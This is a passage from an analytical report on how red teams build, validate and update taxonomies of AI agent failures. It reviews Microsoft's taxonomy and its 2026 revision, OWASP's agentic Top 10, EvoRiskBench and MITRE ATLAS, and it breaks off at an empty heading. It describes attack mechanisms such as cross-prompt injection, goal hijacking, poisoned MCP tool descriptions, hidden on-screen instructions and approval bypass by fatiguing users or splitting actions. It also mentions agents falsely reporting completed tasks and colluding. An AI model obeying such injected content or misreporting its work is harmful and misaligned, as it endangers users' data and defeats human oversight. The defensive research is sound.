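Li and colleagues wrote down their rules for forming categories. They merged labels that described the same mechanism in different words. They split failures that looked alike but differed in their cause, the signs that would reveal them or how to fix them. They kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis or engineering. After every change, they recoded the earlier cases. Under these rules, failed tool calls fall into two categories, because an agent that invents a wrong argument needs a different fix from a service that is offline.

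Pitre and colleagues also had software subdivide any label with more than 600 entries. This size limit is convenient for a large automated analysis, but a category can be large because one failure is very common. The repair rule seems better for a red team. It would justify Microsoft's 2026 decision to split off goal hijacking if changing an agent's goal calls for different defences.

Finer categories usually make it harder for labellers to agree. In *RoboGaze* (2026), which classifies errors in AI-generated robot videos, agreement (measured by kappa) was 0.76 on whether there was a failure, 0.68 on its broad dimension and 0.58 on its exact type. Most disagreements about the exact type were between neighbouring types in the same dimension. A team can therefore publish counts for the broad groups and use the fine categories for repairs.

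Agreement with expert labels depends on more than the number of categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) had the same panel of language models label traces with two lists. The panel's agreement with experts on the broad area, measured by kappa, was 0.516 with a handmade list of 20 categories and 0.682 with a list of 29 derived from traces.

Li and colleagues added a new type only if several GitHub records showed the same mechanism. This rule keeps a taxonomy tidy but could exclude a rare and expensive failure. Al Hasan and Biswas kept "resource overprovisioning" based on two issues. In one, an assistant set up an oversized database, and the developer noticed six months later, when a bill for $2,400 arrived. A red team could put such cases in a provisional category until it has looked for more.

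### Mechanism or aim

Red teams can group attacks by how they work or by what the attacker wants. A taxonomy that also covers accidents can't group failures mainly by aim, because accidents have none. Grouping by mechanism also matches fixes more closely, since a developer would fix the same weakness whether a hidden instruction made the agent steal a file or delete it.

*Agents of Chaos: A Systematization of Knowledge (SoK) on Malicious Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sorts each attack by its decisive mechanism and records its aim and impact separately. (The study by Shapira and colleagues with the same main title is a different work.) An attack counts as memory poisoning only if it couldn't work without the poisoned memory, not if memory is just one way to deliver an instruction. The attack on Microsoft's test email assistant qualifies because it depended on the stored instruction.

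Some attacks have no single decisive mechanism. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes each threat on four dimensions, including the part of the system affected and the security property violated, and allows several labels on each, so testers don't have to choose one mechanism. This preserves more information but requires more decisions, and some dimensions are harder to label than others. In *EvoRiskBench* (2026), 20 people with relevant backgrounds classified 11 scenarios without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.904 on where the risk entered the system and 0.723 on its effect. Eleven scenarios are too few to be conclusive, but the higher agreement on entry point gives some support for using the route or mechanism as the main heading.

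### Keeping the source visible

Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy doesn't link its entries to their sources. A simple way to fill this gap is to show how many cases in each category came from each type of source. Al Hasan and Biswas print the number of issues and papers beside each category, and Li and colleagues do the same for each of their 65 types. "Tool misuse", for example, has 11 cases from papers and 178 from GitHub, while "planning failure" has 32 from papers and 8 from GitHub. The counts show which categories are based mainly on research and which on developers' reports.

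A red team could use separate columns for interviews, design reviews, tests and incidents, and link each count to the original records. It should also count independent sources, because one talkative interviewee or one badly built product can fill a category. Li and colleagues drew 1,196 failures from 467 GitHub reports and code changes, 301 of which contained more than one failure, so they checked whether their results held when they removed the ten largest projects or limited how much any one project could contribute.

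## How can a taxonomy be validated?

A red team can record where every category came from and still have a poor taxonomy. "Validated" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Suitable test | What a good result doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Do practitioners recognise the categories? | Show them the list and ask whether it matches their experience | That the list is complete |
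| Can newcomers apply them? | Give people the definitions and some unfamiliar cases, then compare their answers | That the categories are worth having |
| Do independently made taxonomies agree? | Match lists from teams that used different evidence and didn't see each other's work | That nothing is missing, since both teams may have overlooked the same failure |
| How much is missing? | Estimate how often the next failure will be of a new type | Which failures are missing, or how severe they are |

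### Do practitioners recognise the categories?

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of software faults in agents and then asked 145 developers to judge it. They took the faults from 40 popular Python projects on GitHub. After removing irrelevant items, partly using a language model, they had 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes. They drew a random sample of 385 from these, with the same proportions of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications as the full set.

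A sample of 385 is the usual size for estimating a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence, but it is too small to find every type of fault. If a type makes up one in 1,000 items, a random sample of this size will miss it about 68% of the time.

Two of the researchers coded the sample in batches of 25 and discussed unclear cases after each batch. They ended up with 34 fault types in 14 categories, which they grouped into four areas: reasoning and control, context and memory, tools and integration, and infrastructure. The largest category, with 72 faults, covers software dependencies and set-up, such as a package that won't install on the user's version of Python. The taxonomy covers bugs, so a red team would find few attacks in it.

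Shah and colleagues report no kappa for the 34 fault types, so readers don't know whether the two coders would have made the same decisions separately. The paper's three kappa values measure agreement about the projects. Two annotators scored 0.32 when they first decided which projects to include, and 0.83 after they had clarified the criteria. The third value, 0.86, is for sorting the projects into frameworks, applications, libraries and tools.

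The published counts also fall short of the full 385 faults. The 14 categories add up to 370, the symptoms to 352 and the root causes to 361, and the paper doesn't explain the gaps. The reason may be harmless, but if the 15 faults missing from the categories didn't fit any of them, they would be the most useful cases for judging whether the taxonomy is complete.

Shah and colleagues also looked for links between symptoms and causes, which could show whether the categories help with diagnosis. Of the 28 dependency installation errors, 26 came from "dependency drift", meaning that outside software had changed. This link isn't very informative, because the two labels mean nearly the same thing. A more useful finding is that half of the 24 cases of odd agent behaviour came from trouble keeping track of the agent's state. However, the researchers found these links in the same faults they had used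 to build the categories, so someone should check the links on new faults.

Shah and colleagues recruited survey respondents by inviting leading contributors to the 40 projects and advertising in online communities for agent developers. Respondents saw the whole taxonomy, rated the practical relevance of each fault type from 1 to 5, and could then describe anything missing or unclear.

| Measure | Result |
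|---|---|
| Mean relevance | 3.97 out of 5 |
| Ratings of 4 or 5 | 74.9% of 4,930 |
| Fault types that most respondents rated 4 or 5 | 33 of 34 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.91 |
| Respondents who found that the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience | 122 of 145 (published as 83.8%, although it works out at 84.1%) |

The ratings are good evidence that developers recognise the categories. The one type that fell short was errors in how a user interface displays information, which 46.2% of respondents rated 4 or 5. This lower share is plausible, since many agents run without such an interface.

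But the ratings provide very little evidence of completeness, because people rated only the faults on the list. If Shah and colleagues had left out every fault involving tools and integration, the taxonomy would have lost one of its four areas, but its overall mean rating would hardly have changed. The other three areas have mean ratings of 4.00, 3.94 and 3.93, so the overall mean would still have been between 3.93 and 4.00.

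Cronbach's alpha doesn't help with this either. It measures whether people who give one item a high rating tend to give the others high ratings too. If the items vary by similar amounts, the formula is:

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

Here k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. With 34 items, an average correlation of only 0.23 gives an alpha of 0.91. Ten items with the same correlation would give about 0.75, so part of the high score comes from the length of the questionnaire. Alpha also rises if some respondents rate every item generously and others rate every item strictly, even though the two groups disagree. A fault that isn't in the questionnaire can't affect alpha.

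The 83.8% figure is a share of respondents, not of faults, and Shah and colleagues describe these respondents' answers in two ways. According to the introduction, they said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered, which sounds closer to a measure of completeness. According to the results, they said that it broadly reflected their experience, which someone could say even after encountering several faults that don't fit.

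The choice of respondents may also have made the result more favourable. Some had worked on the projects that supplied the faults, so they were partly recognising their own bugs. Fewer than half had at least a year's experience with agents. People with under six months' experience gave the highest average rating (4.13) and those with over a year the lowest (3.91), but the differences weren't statistically significant.

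The written comments were more useful for finding gaps. Respondents described five kinds of problem that the taxonomy covered poorly:

- Output that has the right format but is wrong, including reports of success when the code doesn't compile.
- Agents misunderstanding each other or handing tasks around in a circle.
- Work that stops because the system never asks a person for the approval it needs.
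- Records too poor to show what the agent did between steps.
- Agents that keep calling outside services after they have finished the task.

Shah and colleagues accept that the survey "does not establish completeness". A red team could get closer by having people describe their own recent failures, as in an interview, before they see the taxonomy and try to file them. The team could then calculate the share of failures that fit a category and treat the rest as candidates for new ones.

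### Can newcomers apply them?

People can recognise a category and still use it differently from the team that wrote it. *EvoRiskBench*, a set of tests for attacks that reach an agent through outside content, therefore collected both opinions and classifications from 20 volunteers. Its taxonomy has nine entry points, such as memory, files and messages from other agents, and five effects, such as data tampering. The volunteers were new to the taxonomy but rated their familiarity with agents and agent security at about 4 out of 5.

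| | Entry points | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 9 | 5 |
| Clarity, out of 5 | 4.24 | 4.51 |
| Distinctiveness, out of 5 | 3.91 | 4.18 |
| Volunteers who agreed that coverage was good | 100% | 95% |
| Volunteers who saw no obvious missing category | 75% | 85% |
| Scenarios classified without seeing the intended answer | 6 | 5 |
| Volunteers who chose the intended answer, by scenario | 90–100% | 75–95% |
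| Fleiss' kappa | 0.904 | 0.723 |

Most volunteers chose the intended category in all 11 scenarios. Of their 220 answers, 203 (about 92%) were right. Kappa across all scenarios was 0.841.

The volunteers thought the effects were clearer and more distinct than the entry points, but they agreed less when classifying scenarios by effect. Much of the gap comes from one effect scenario, where five of the 20 people chose a different answer from the intended one. With so few scenarios, the gap could be due to the particular examples used. Still, it is a good reason to have people classify cases as well as asking them whether the definitions seem clear.

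The two questions about coverage also drew different answers. Every volunteer agreed that the entry points had good coverage, but a quarter didn't say that the list was free of obvious gaps. A researcher who asked only the first question could have reported unanimous support.

The test was easier than real use in some respects. Six scenarios can't cover nine entry points, so at least three went untested. The researchers also chose scenarios they considered representative, whereas a red team often has to classify messy cases that fall between categories. In their comments, volunteers reported the most trouble with the boundaries around communication between agents and delegation to subagents. The researchers used these comments to improve the definitions but don't report testing the new wording.

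They did check that every category can occur in a running agent, which Microsoft's 2025 whitepaper doesn't show for most of its entries. They built ten attacks for each of the 45 combinations of entry point and effect and ran them on nine agents, each pairing a model with agent software. Every entry point and every effect appeared in at least one combination where all ten attacks worked on some agent. These results show that none of the categories is purely hypothetical, but they don't show how common the failures are, because the researchers had kept only attacks that succeeded in at least two of three trial runs.

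A red team could run a stricter classification test on its taxonomy. Three cases per entry would mean 81 cases for Microsoft's 27 entries. Some cases should be borderline and some should fit no category, with "none of these" as a permitted answer. The participants should not have helped write the definitions, and they should include the product engineers and risk managers who are meant to use them. The team should publish which categories people confused, because a single kappa can be high even when people often confuse two of the categories.

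### Do independently made taxonomies agree?

If two teams work separately from different evidence and arrive at similar categories, those categories are less likely to reflect one team's habits. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy and OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published that December, look like a good pair to compare.

OWASP opened a public consultation on the first draft of its list with a worldwide call, where the guest experts included people from NIST and Microsoft. According to OWASP (2025), the work took more than a year and drew on over 100 people. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, mention hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. A board of outside experts also reviewed the list. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, says the group built on OWASP's earlier publications and combined real incidents and exploits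 with experts' views.

The press release and launch post don't explain how the group chose these ten entries or their order. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the entries "are not theoretical risks", but their post names an example for only six. The four without one are identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. In his later slides, Sotiropoulos illustrates cascading failures with an unnamed scenario in which a false alarm spreads through a group of defensive agents until they shut down healthy systems.

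The table below compares OWASP's definitions, as summarised in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, with the 2025 taxonomy. Matching entries takes some judgement, so another reader might pair a few differently.

| OWASP entry | Closest entries in Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | XPIA | Partly: XPIA is one way to redirect an agent's goal |
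| Tool misuse and exploitation | Excessive agency; misinterpretation of instructions; function compromise and malicious functions | Partly: Microsoft spreads these failures over several entries |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Incorrect permissions | Fairly closely |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Function compromise and malicious functions | Partly: OWASP also includes registries and update channels |
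| Unexpected code execution | Insufficient isolation | Partly: isolation limits the damage after code runs |
| Memory and context poisoning | Memory poisoning and theft; targeted knowledge base poisoning | Closely, apart from theft |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Agent impersonation; agent flow manipulation | Partly: OWASP also includes intercepted messages |
| Cascading failures | None | No clear match |
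| Human–agent trust exploitation | Human-in-the-loop bypass | Partly: OWASP stresses misplaced trust, Microsoft the failed approval |
| Rogue agents | Agent compromise | Partly: OWASP also includes agents that drift without an attacker |

Nine of the ten OWASP entries have at least a partial counterpart in Microsoft's taxonomy, but most of Microsoft's 11 safety failures, including harms of allocation, parasocial relationships and organisational knowledge loss, are missing from the OWASP list. OWASP was choosing ten security risks for people to deal with first, so their absence isn't evidence against them. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications includes misinformation and unbounded consumption, which are close to Microsoft's *hallucinations* and *resource exhaustion*.

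The overlap is weak evidence that the shared categories are right, because Microsoft's red team and OWASP influenced each other. OWASP built its Top 10 on a catalogue of agent threats that had already influenced the Microsoft team. Two members of that team, Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones, then sat on OWASP's review board, and others helped review the list. In Microsoft's account, Bryan called this an opportunity to "help shape" the list.

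Microsoft's approval of the OWASP list is therefore closer to recognition by practitioners than to an independent result, though this doesn't make the list worse, and a reviewer who knows the subject well can catch mistakes. The differences between the groups' lists may be more informative than the similarities, because the groups had plenty of chances to align them. For example, OWASP gave cascading failures their own entry, while Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy had no entry for them. One explanation is that Microsoft treats the spread of a failure as part of the failure's effects.

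OWASP has since tried a more independent check on its list for language-model applications. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes the new edition as the first to compare the community's ranking with a large body of incident data. He says the experts' views and the data matched most clearly on excessive agency, which came third. Incident records can contradict the experts' judgments where another panel from the same community would probably repeat them. But these records are also incomplete, because many failures never become public.

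Shah and colleagues' taxonomy is more independent of Microsoft's, because it doesn't cite the Microsoft whitepaper and is based on bug reports instead of red-team tests. But the two lists are hard to compare because they describe such different things. For example, Shah and colleagues file wrong timestamps and screenshots that the system couldn't save under "memory management", while Microsoft's memory entry is about attackers. To learn much from a comparison, a team needs independent lists that cover the same kind of failure.

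A red team could test its taxonomy by giving the same 100 raw failure records to two groups who haven't seen the taxonomy or each other's work, and asking each group to form its own categories. The category names would differ, but the team could check which records both groups had grouped together. If one group consistently separated records that the other combined, the team would know which boundaries needed a rule.

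Even taxonomies that were truly independent could share a gap. EvoRiskBench compares its categories with eight earlier sets of security tests for agents. By its assessment, none of the eight fully covers attacks through communication between agents or through delegation to subagents, and only one fully covers attacks through MCP services. The assessment is not disinterested, because EvoRiskBench's own tests would fill these gaps. But if the assessment is right, someone could have compared all eight and found broad agreement without noticing what was missing.

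### How much is missing?

A team can't count failures it has never seen, but it can estimate how likely the next one is to be new. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

P(next failure is of an unseen type) ≈ n₁ / N

The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about n₁/N, where N is the number of failures observed so far and n₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If a team has classified 200 failures and 12 types have appeared exactly once, that chance is about 12/200, or 6%.

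To see why this works, suppose one of the 200 failures is removed from the collection at random. Its type would be missing from the other 199 only if that type appeared only once. This is true of 12 of the 200 failures, so the chance of removing one whose type is missing from the rest is 6%. If the next failure comes from the same source as the others, its chance of being a new type should be about the same.

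The 6% is uncertain. If another eight types appeared exactly twice, a common approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 11%. The estimate also doesn't measure how many types are missing, since the 6% could consist of one fairly common type or dozens of rare ones. It doesn't account for severity either, so the missing types could include one that destroys a company's database.

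The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new category also depends on how the team forms its categories. The smallest of Shah and colleagues' 14 categories contains five faults. Because no category contains exactly one, the estimate is zero, even though survey respondents readily named gaps. Li and colleagues add a type only after several GitHub records show the same mechanism, which would have a similar effect. To use the estimate, a team has to keep one-off cases as separate types until it has done the calculation.

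The more serious problem for a red team is that the method assumes the failures are a random sample, drawn independently from the population the team wants to know about, such as all the failures that happen to customers. A red team's findings differ from such a sample in several ways.

Testers repeat attacks that work. Suppose 101 of the 200 findings are versions of one attack. If the team counts them as a single finding, it has 100 observations. As long as that attack's failure type also appears in other findings, 12 types still appear only once, and the estimate doubles to 12%. The prize competition that Zou and colleagues studied is an extreme case because so many of its attacks were copied.

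Testers can also make the estimate too high by looking for new kinds of failure and moving on after finding one example of each. Their records will then contain many types that appear only once, although some of these may be common in ordinary use. Planning tests from the taxonomy lowers the estimate, because the records fill up with cases of known types.

The estimate applies to future findings only as long as the systems and their attackers stay roughly the same. Findings from last year's email assistants, for example, may be of little use in predicting how an agent that has just gained a memory or new tools will fail.

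Some of this is easy to correct. A team can count each failure type at most once per engagement, so that one productive attack doesn't dominate the data. It can also make separate estimates for each kind of system and leave out findings from tests that targeted a particular category. The records still won't be a random sample, but they will be closer to one.

A small random sample is better for this purpose. If the company's privacy rules allow it, the team could choose traces at random from agents in use, have people look for failures without consulting the taxonomy, and apply the Good–Turing estimate to the results. This takes a lot of reading because most traces will probably contain no failure. It also won't reveal much about rare attacks, which may not appear in the sample.

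With a similar sample, the team can test its finished taxonomy directly by freezing the categories, collecting new failures and counting how many fit none of them. If three out of 100 don't fit, the taxonomy misses an estimated 3% of failures. If all 100 fit, it could still miss up to about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). This test is simpler than Good–Turing and doesn't depend on how many types appear once, but the classifiers must be free to answer "none of these". The team can also use real incidents that happened after the taxonomy was finished, although they aren't a random sample either.

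Random sampling works badly for attacks, but two teams can estimate how many types of failure they have missed by testing the same system without sharing their findings. Suppose one team finds 20 types, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 types, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the types that exist, the total is 15/0.6 = 25. Together the teams have found 23, so they have missed about two.

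Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that one team's success in finding a type doesn't make the other team more likely to find it. But some failures are easy for everyone to find, and two teams working from the same taxonomy will look in the same places. Both problems increase the overlap and make the estimate of what is missing too low. The teams should therefore start with different instructions and treat the estimate as a minimum.

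## How is a taxonomy kept current?

Even a well-tested taxonomy goes out of date as developers give agents new abilities and attackers find ways to misuse those abilities. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents the taxonomy as a first version and invites outsiders to contribute. Fourteen months later, in June 2026, Microsoft announced version 2.0, which adds seven failure modes, expands the mitigations and draws on a year of red-team engagements.

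### Microsoft's reasons for the revision

Microsoft gives four reasons. One is the sudden popularity of open-source agent frameworks, especially OpenClaw, which came out in January 2026. Within 48 hours, people had used it to create more than 2,100 agents. A security audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. In the first week, over 1,800 installations were leaking access keys and other credentials. OpenClaw's marketplace also contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which posed as trading bots to steal credentials.

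These figures show how quickly an insecure framework spread, but not all of them are evidence of new kinds of agent failure. Leaked access keys are an old problem. The malicious plugins are better evidence, because an agent reads a plugin's instructions and may follow them.

Another reason is that MCP came into general use and, according to Microsoft, poisoned tool descriptions went from a theoretical risk to a practical one. The company also cites computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking. Its final reason is what the red team learned from twelve months of testing deployed agents.

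Microsoft doesn't give a specific reason for every addition. Three (supply chain compromise, MCP abuse and visual attacks) clearly follow from new products and protocols. The other four don't depend on anything that appeared after April 2025, so the first version could have included them. The revision therefore seems to correct some omissions as well as respond to changes in agents.

### The seven new failure modes

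| Addition | What happens | Closest 2025 entries | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or tool from an outside supplier carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Function compromise and malicious functions | The harmful part can be ordinary language instead of code |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to serve the task redirect the agent to another goal | Agent compromise; XPIA | The attacker doesn't need to take over the whole agent |
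| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent assigning the work doesn't check | Agent impersonation; incorrect permissions | Permissions grow as agents delegate work |
| Computer-use agent (CUA) visual attack | Screen content that looks harmless to people contains instructions for the agent | XPIA | The instructions arrive through images, tiny text or screen layout |
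| Session context contamination | An attacker introduces information early in a session that biases later steps | Memory poisoning; XPIA | The attack can work without long-term memory |
| MCP/plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into a protocol, for example by making one server override another | Function compromise and malicious functions | The entry covers weaknesses specific to these protocols |
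| Capability/architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, memory interfaces or the rules for when it asks for approval | None | Leaking the agent's design counts as a failure in itself |

Microsoft links only goal hijacking and MCP abuse to older entries, so the other matches are a matter of judgement. It says the visual attack has no meaningful precedent in the first version, but this is debatable because a screen can display the same kind of hidden instructions that XPIA already covered.

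Capability disclosure, in which an agent reveals its tools and approval rules, is perhaps the most useful addition. An attacker who knows which actions are possible and what to avoid triggering can plan the next step without guessing. When a chatbot reveals its instructions, by contrast, the damage is mostly to the company's reputation.

*Clawed and Dangerous*, a March 2026 analysis of open agent systems, gives some outside support for two of the additions, since its nine classes of failure include supply-chain compromise and the abuse of delegation between agents. Both lists were written in response to the same new products, though, so they may omit the same failures.

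The additions also create new overlaps. Suppose hidden text on a supplier's website causes a purchasing agent to buy from that supplier regardless of price. A tester could file this as a visual attack because of how the instruction arrived, as goal hijacking because it changed the agent's goal, or as XPIA because the agent followed an instruction in outside content.

A malicious MCP server from a public registry is similarly hard to classify. Microsoft lists poisoned tool descriptions under MCP abuse, but its definition of supply chain compromise also covers instructions in tool definitions from registries. This is a practical concern, because TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) reports that Microsoft issued guidance on this attack on 30 June. A boundary rule could reserve MCP abuse for cases that depend on how the protocol works, such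 as one server overriding another, and put other malicious components under supply chain compromise.

Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention merging or removing any of the 27 older entries. If version 2.0 keeps them all, it has 34. Anyone with findings labelled under the first version needs to know which definitions changed as well as which names are new.

### What the engagements found

Microsoft's testers exploited bypass of human approval more consistently than any other failure, at "very high frequency". They tired users with requests, split serious actions into small steps, and influenced agents that decided for themselves when to ask for approval. In several engagements, an outside input started a chain that needed no human action after the user had launched the agent. Some of these chains ended with stolen data or access to further systems.

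This result doesn't necessarily mean that approval steps are the weakest part of an agent. A tester who wants to cause serious damage usually has to get past them, so successful attacks will often include a bypass. The result also depends on how many of the agents had approval steps, which Microsoft doesn't report.

The testers found XPIA and memory poisoning at "high frequency", often together. XPIA was their most reliable way into a system. Session context contamination was hard to detect because most systems didn't monitor whole sessions. Many of the most damaging attacks began with details of the agent's design, which testers could often get just by asking.

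Pete Bryan listed four "more immediate challenges" when he spoke to Lemos in May 2025. Three of them (XPIA, approval bypass and memory poisoning) were among the most frequent failures in these findings a year later. The fourth, agent compromise, doesn't appear among the reported patterns. Bryan also described memory poisoning as fairly simple to carry out and hard to detect, which fits the later results.

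The match is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the prediction. Bryan already had experience with agents in development, and his own team carried out the later engagements. Testers who considered these failures urgent probably spent more time on them.

None of the ten failure modes that Bryan and colleagues labelled "novel" in 2025 appears in the reported patterns, which consist of older failures that agents make worse and entries that Microsoft added in 2026. Perhaps the red team tested few multi-agent systems, where Bryan and colleagues expected the novel security failures to occur, or perhaps those failures are harder to cause than the team thought. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without a breakdown of the systems tested.

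Microsoft says that the engagements "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" but doesn't name the falsified ones. It is also unclear what would falsify an entry. If an entry only claims that a failure can happen, a year without finding it doesn't prove the claim wrong. Suppose the team tested 30 randomly chosen systems for agent injection and never succeeded. The share of vulnerable systems could still be almost 10%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range:

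1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

With ten systems, the limit would be about 26%. A claim that a failure is common is much easier to disprove, but the 2025 whitepaper contains few such claims.

The announcement doesn't give the number of engagements, systems or attempts, so "very high frequency" could describe nine systems out of ten or 90 out of 100. One line per failure mode would help a lot, such as "approval bypass: tested in 40 systems with approval steps, successful in 31" (invented numbers). Totals across many products wouldn't reveal the weaknesses of individual ones, which Microsoft may have good reasons not to publish.

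Some of the new mitigations follow these findings closely. Microsoft recommends showing each part of a combined action separately in approval requests, writing those requests from the tool calls instead of the agent's description, and using fixed rules to decide when to ask for approval. It also recommends checking the identity of other agents, verifying outside components and limiting how much outside content can influence a session. But Microsoft lists no specific mitigation for visual attacks, goal hijacking or capability disclosure in the announcement, although it requires tests for all three on agents that touch production data.

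### Why are there no new safety failures?

All seven additions involve an attacker or help one, and none is a safety failure in the 2025 sense. In the first version, 11 of the 27 entries were safety failures. If each addition had the same chance of being one, a set of seven would include none only about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Agents changed in ways that gave attackers new opportunities, and three of Microsoft's four reasons concern such changes. The older safety entries may also have been broad enough to cover any new accidents the team saw.

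But the red team's methods probably also affect which failures it finds. A tester who spends a few days trying to steal data won't see employees gradually lose the skills to check an agent's work. Microsoft's instructions to its testers may also have limited what they found, but Microsoft hasn't published those instructions.

As worded, the new definitions also exclude some accidents. For example, session context contamination requires an adversary, but a colleague's mistake early in a session could bias an agent's later decisions in the same way. An agent could also overstate its permissions by mistake. Better checks might prevent both such accidents and the matching attacks, but a tester following the definitions would have to classify them separately.

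In the same period, other researchers found failures that involved no attacker. *Clawed and Dangerous* classifies security failures, but it includes conflicting instructions that lead an agent to break its constraints and harmless actions that combine into a harmful chain. Shapira and colleagues saw agents falsely report that they had completed a task, and Al Hasan and Biswas found the same in their GitHub data. None of Microsoft's additions clearly covers these false reports.

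Microsoft's own security staff now emphasise this kind of risk. Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft Security, said in October 2026 that agents may collude "without needing to be compromised", according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. She was announcing products that monitor agents, so she had a commercial reason to stress the danger. Still, her statement makes it harder to read the June list as a complete account of what Microsoft considers new, so the list's lack of safety additions is weak evidence that no new kinds of accident appeared.

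### Adding documented attacks

MITRE updates ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, from documented cases. For its OpenClaw investigation, it collected serious incidents reported by security researchers and companies, and matched the attackers' actions to techniques already in ATLAS. It also mapped the sequence of steps in the attacks to find techniques that attackers depended on. This work had produced four case studies and seven new techniques by 9 February 2026 (MITRE, 2026).

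This was only weeks after OpenClaw's release and four months before Microsoft's revision. Starting from cases also lets readers see why a technique is in the catalogue. But it biases the catalogue towards attacks that someone noticed and reported, and techniques specific to one product may become obsolete if people stop using that product.

Outside companies can contribute too. Zenity, a security company, says it helped add a technique for misusing the interfaces of AI services and a case study called SesameOp. Such companies see attacks that MITRE might miss, but they also benefit when a catalogue highlights threats that their products address, so it helps if someone without a product to sell checks the underlying case.

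MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes a simpler process for submitting techniques and a move to monthly releases. MITRE also added a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. Microsoft's taxonomy could use a similar filter, since its entries don't show which failures testers have seen and which Microsoft only expects.

### Keeping the top level fixed

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wanted to add new risks without having to start their comparisons again. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes their models for detecting unsafe behaviour in agents' traces and the taxonomy behind them. The taxonomy classifies every unsafe trace on three dimensions: where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. These dimensions come from *AgentDoG*, which the group released in January 2026. They stay the same for every kind of agent,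 and only the detailed categories within them change.

The researchers allow two kinds of change. They add a category when no existing one describes a risk precisely. For OpenClaw, they added approval bypass and session contamination, and for the coding agent Codex, they added destructive changes to a user's files. When an existing category still applies, they "strengthen" it by spelling out what it means for the new agent. For example, the general failure to check a tool's output includes, for Codex, failing to check test results and build logs.

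They then made test sets of 1,000 traces for general tool use and 500 each for OpenClaw and Codex. Each unsafe trace has one main label on each of the three dimensions, so a developer can compare a detector's results across settings and see, for example, whether it is worse at identifying the source of a risk in coding agents than in other agents.

The comparisons are limited because a strengthened category can cover different events in two settings under the same name. The researchers also used the taxonomy to decide which traces to generate, so the number of traces in each category reflects their design, not how often real agents fail. Traces made this way are unlikely to reveal categories missing from the taxonomy.

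Recording the source, failure and harm separately would still solve part of Microsoft's overlap problem. In the purchasing example, the source is hidden text on a screen, the failure is that the agent pursues a stranger's goal, and the harm is an overpriced order. A tester could record all three without choosing between "visual attack" and "goal hijacking". If the same text later arrived by email, the tester would need to change only the source.

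### Building categories from what doesn't fit

A team can also try to classify new material with someone else's taxonomy and create new categories for whatever doesn't fit. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, did this for agents in the workplace. They started with 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if an agent helped with a task or took it over. They added 222 incidents from three public databases and the 11 failure cases that Shapira and colleagues had documented.

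The team then tried to place all 8,589 items in an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks. A language model sorted the generated scenarios, and people sorted the incidents and failure cases. The team then looked for common themes among the items that didn't fit. Themes that belonged under an existing category became subcategories, and the rest became new categories.

The original taxonomy had 12 categories and 48 subcategories, while the new one has 15 categories and 44 subcategories. These steps only add entries, so the team must also have merged, moved or dropped some subcategories. Anyone with data labelled under the original would need a list of those changes.

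Using different kinds of material clearly helped. One category, geopolitical and security risks, came entirely from the incidents, and none of the 8,356 generated scenarios belonged in it. But 21.3% of the generated scenarios concerned the gradual loss of workers' skills or their ability to oversee agents. Incident databases and short red-team engagements are likely to miss such slow changes.

La Malfa and colleagues point out that these percentages describe the language model's output, not how often failures happen at work. They had 45 workers from ten occupations judge a sample of the scenarios, and the average plausibility rating was 4.03 out of 5, though a plausible scenario may never happen. The workers gave 450 sets of ratings but covered only about 100 different scenarios, because people in the same occupation rated the same ten.

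The team tested the finished taxonomy with 26 other workers, who each classified five new scenarios and could answer "no good fit". They found a suitable category 97.7% of the time with the new taxonomy and 96.2% with the original, a difference of two classifications out of 130. They also found the new taxonomy slightly easier to use (5.75 against 5.46 out of 7). The new taxonomy may suit the workplace better, but this test gives little evidence that it covers more than the original.

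The workers also tried a third taxonomy, which scored 96.9%, but they put 52% of cases into a single broad category for AI safety, failures and limitations. A taxonomy can therefore cover almost every case and still give its users very little information. A red team that counts only the findings that don't fit its taxonomy would miss this problem.

### The cost of changing categories

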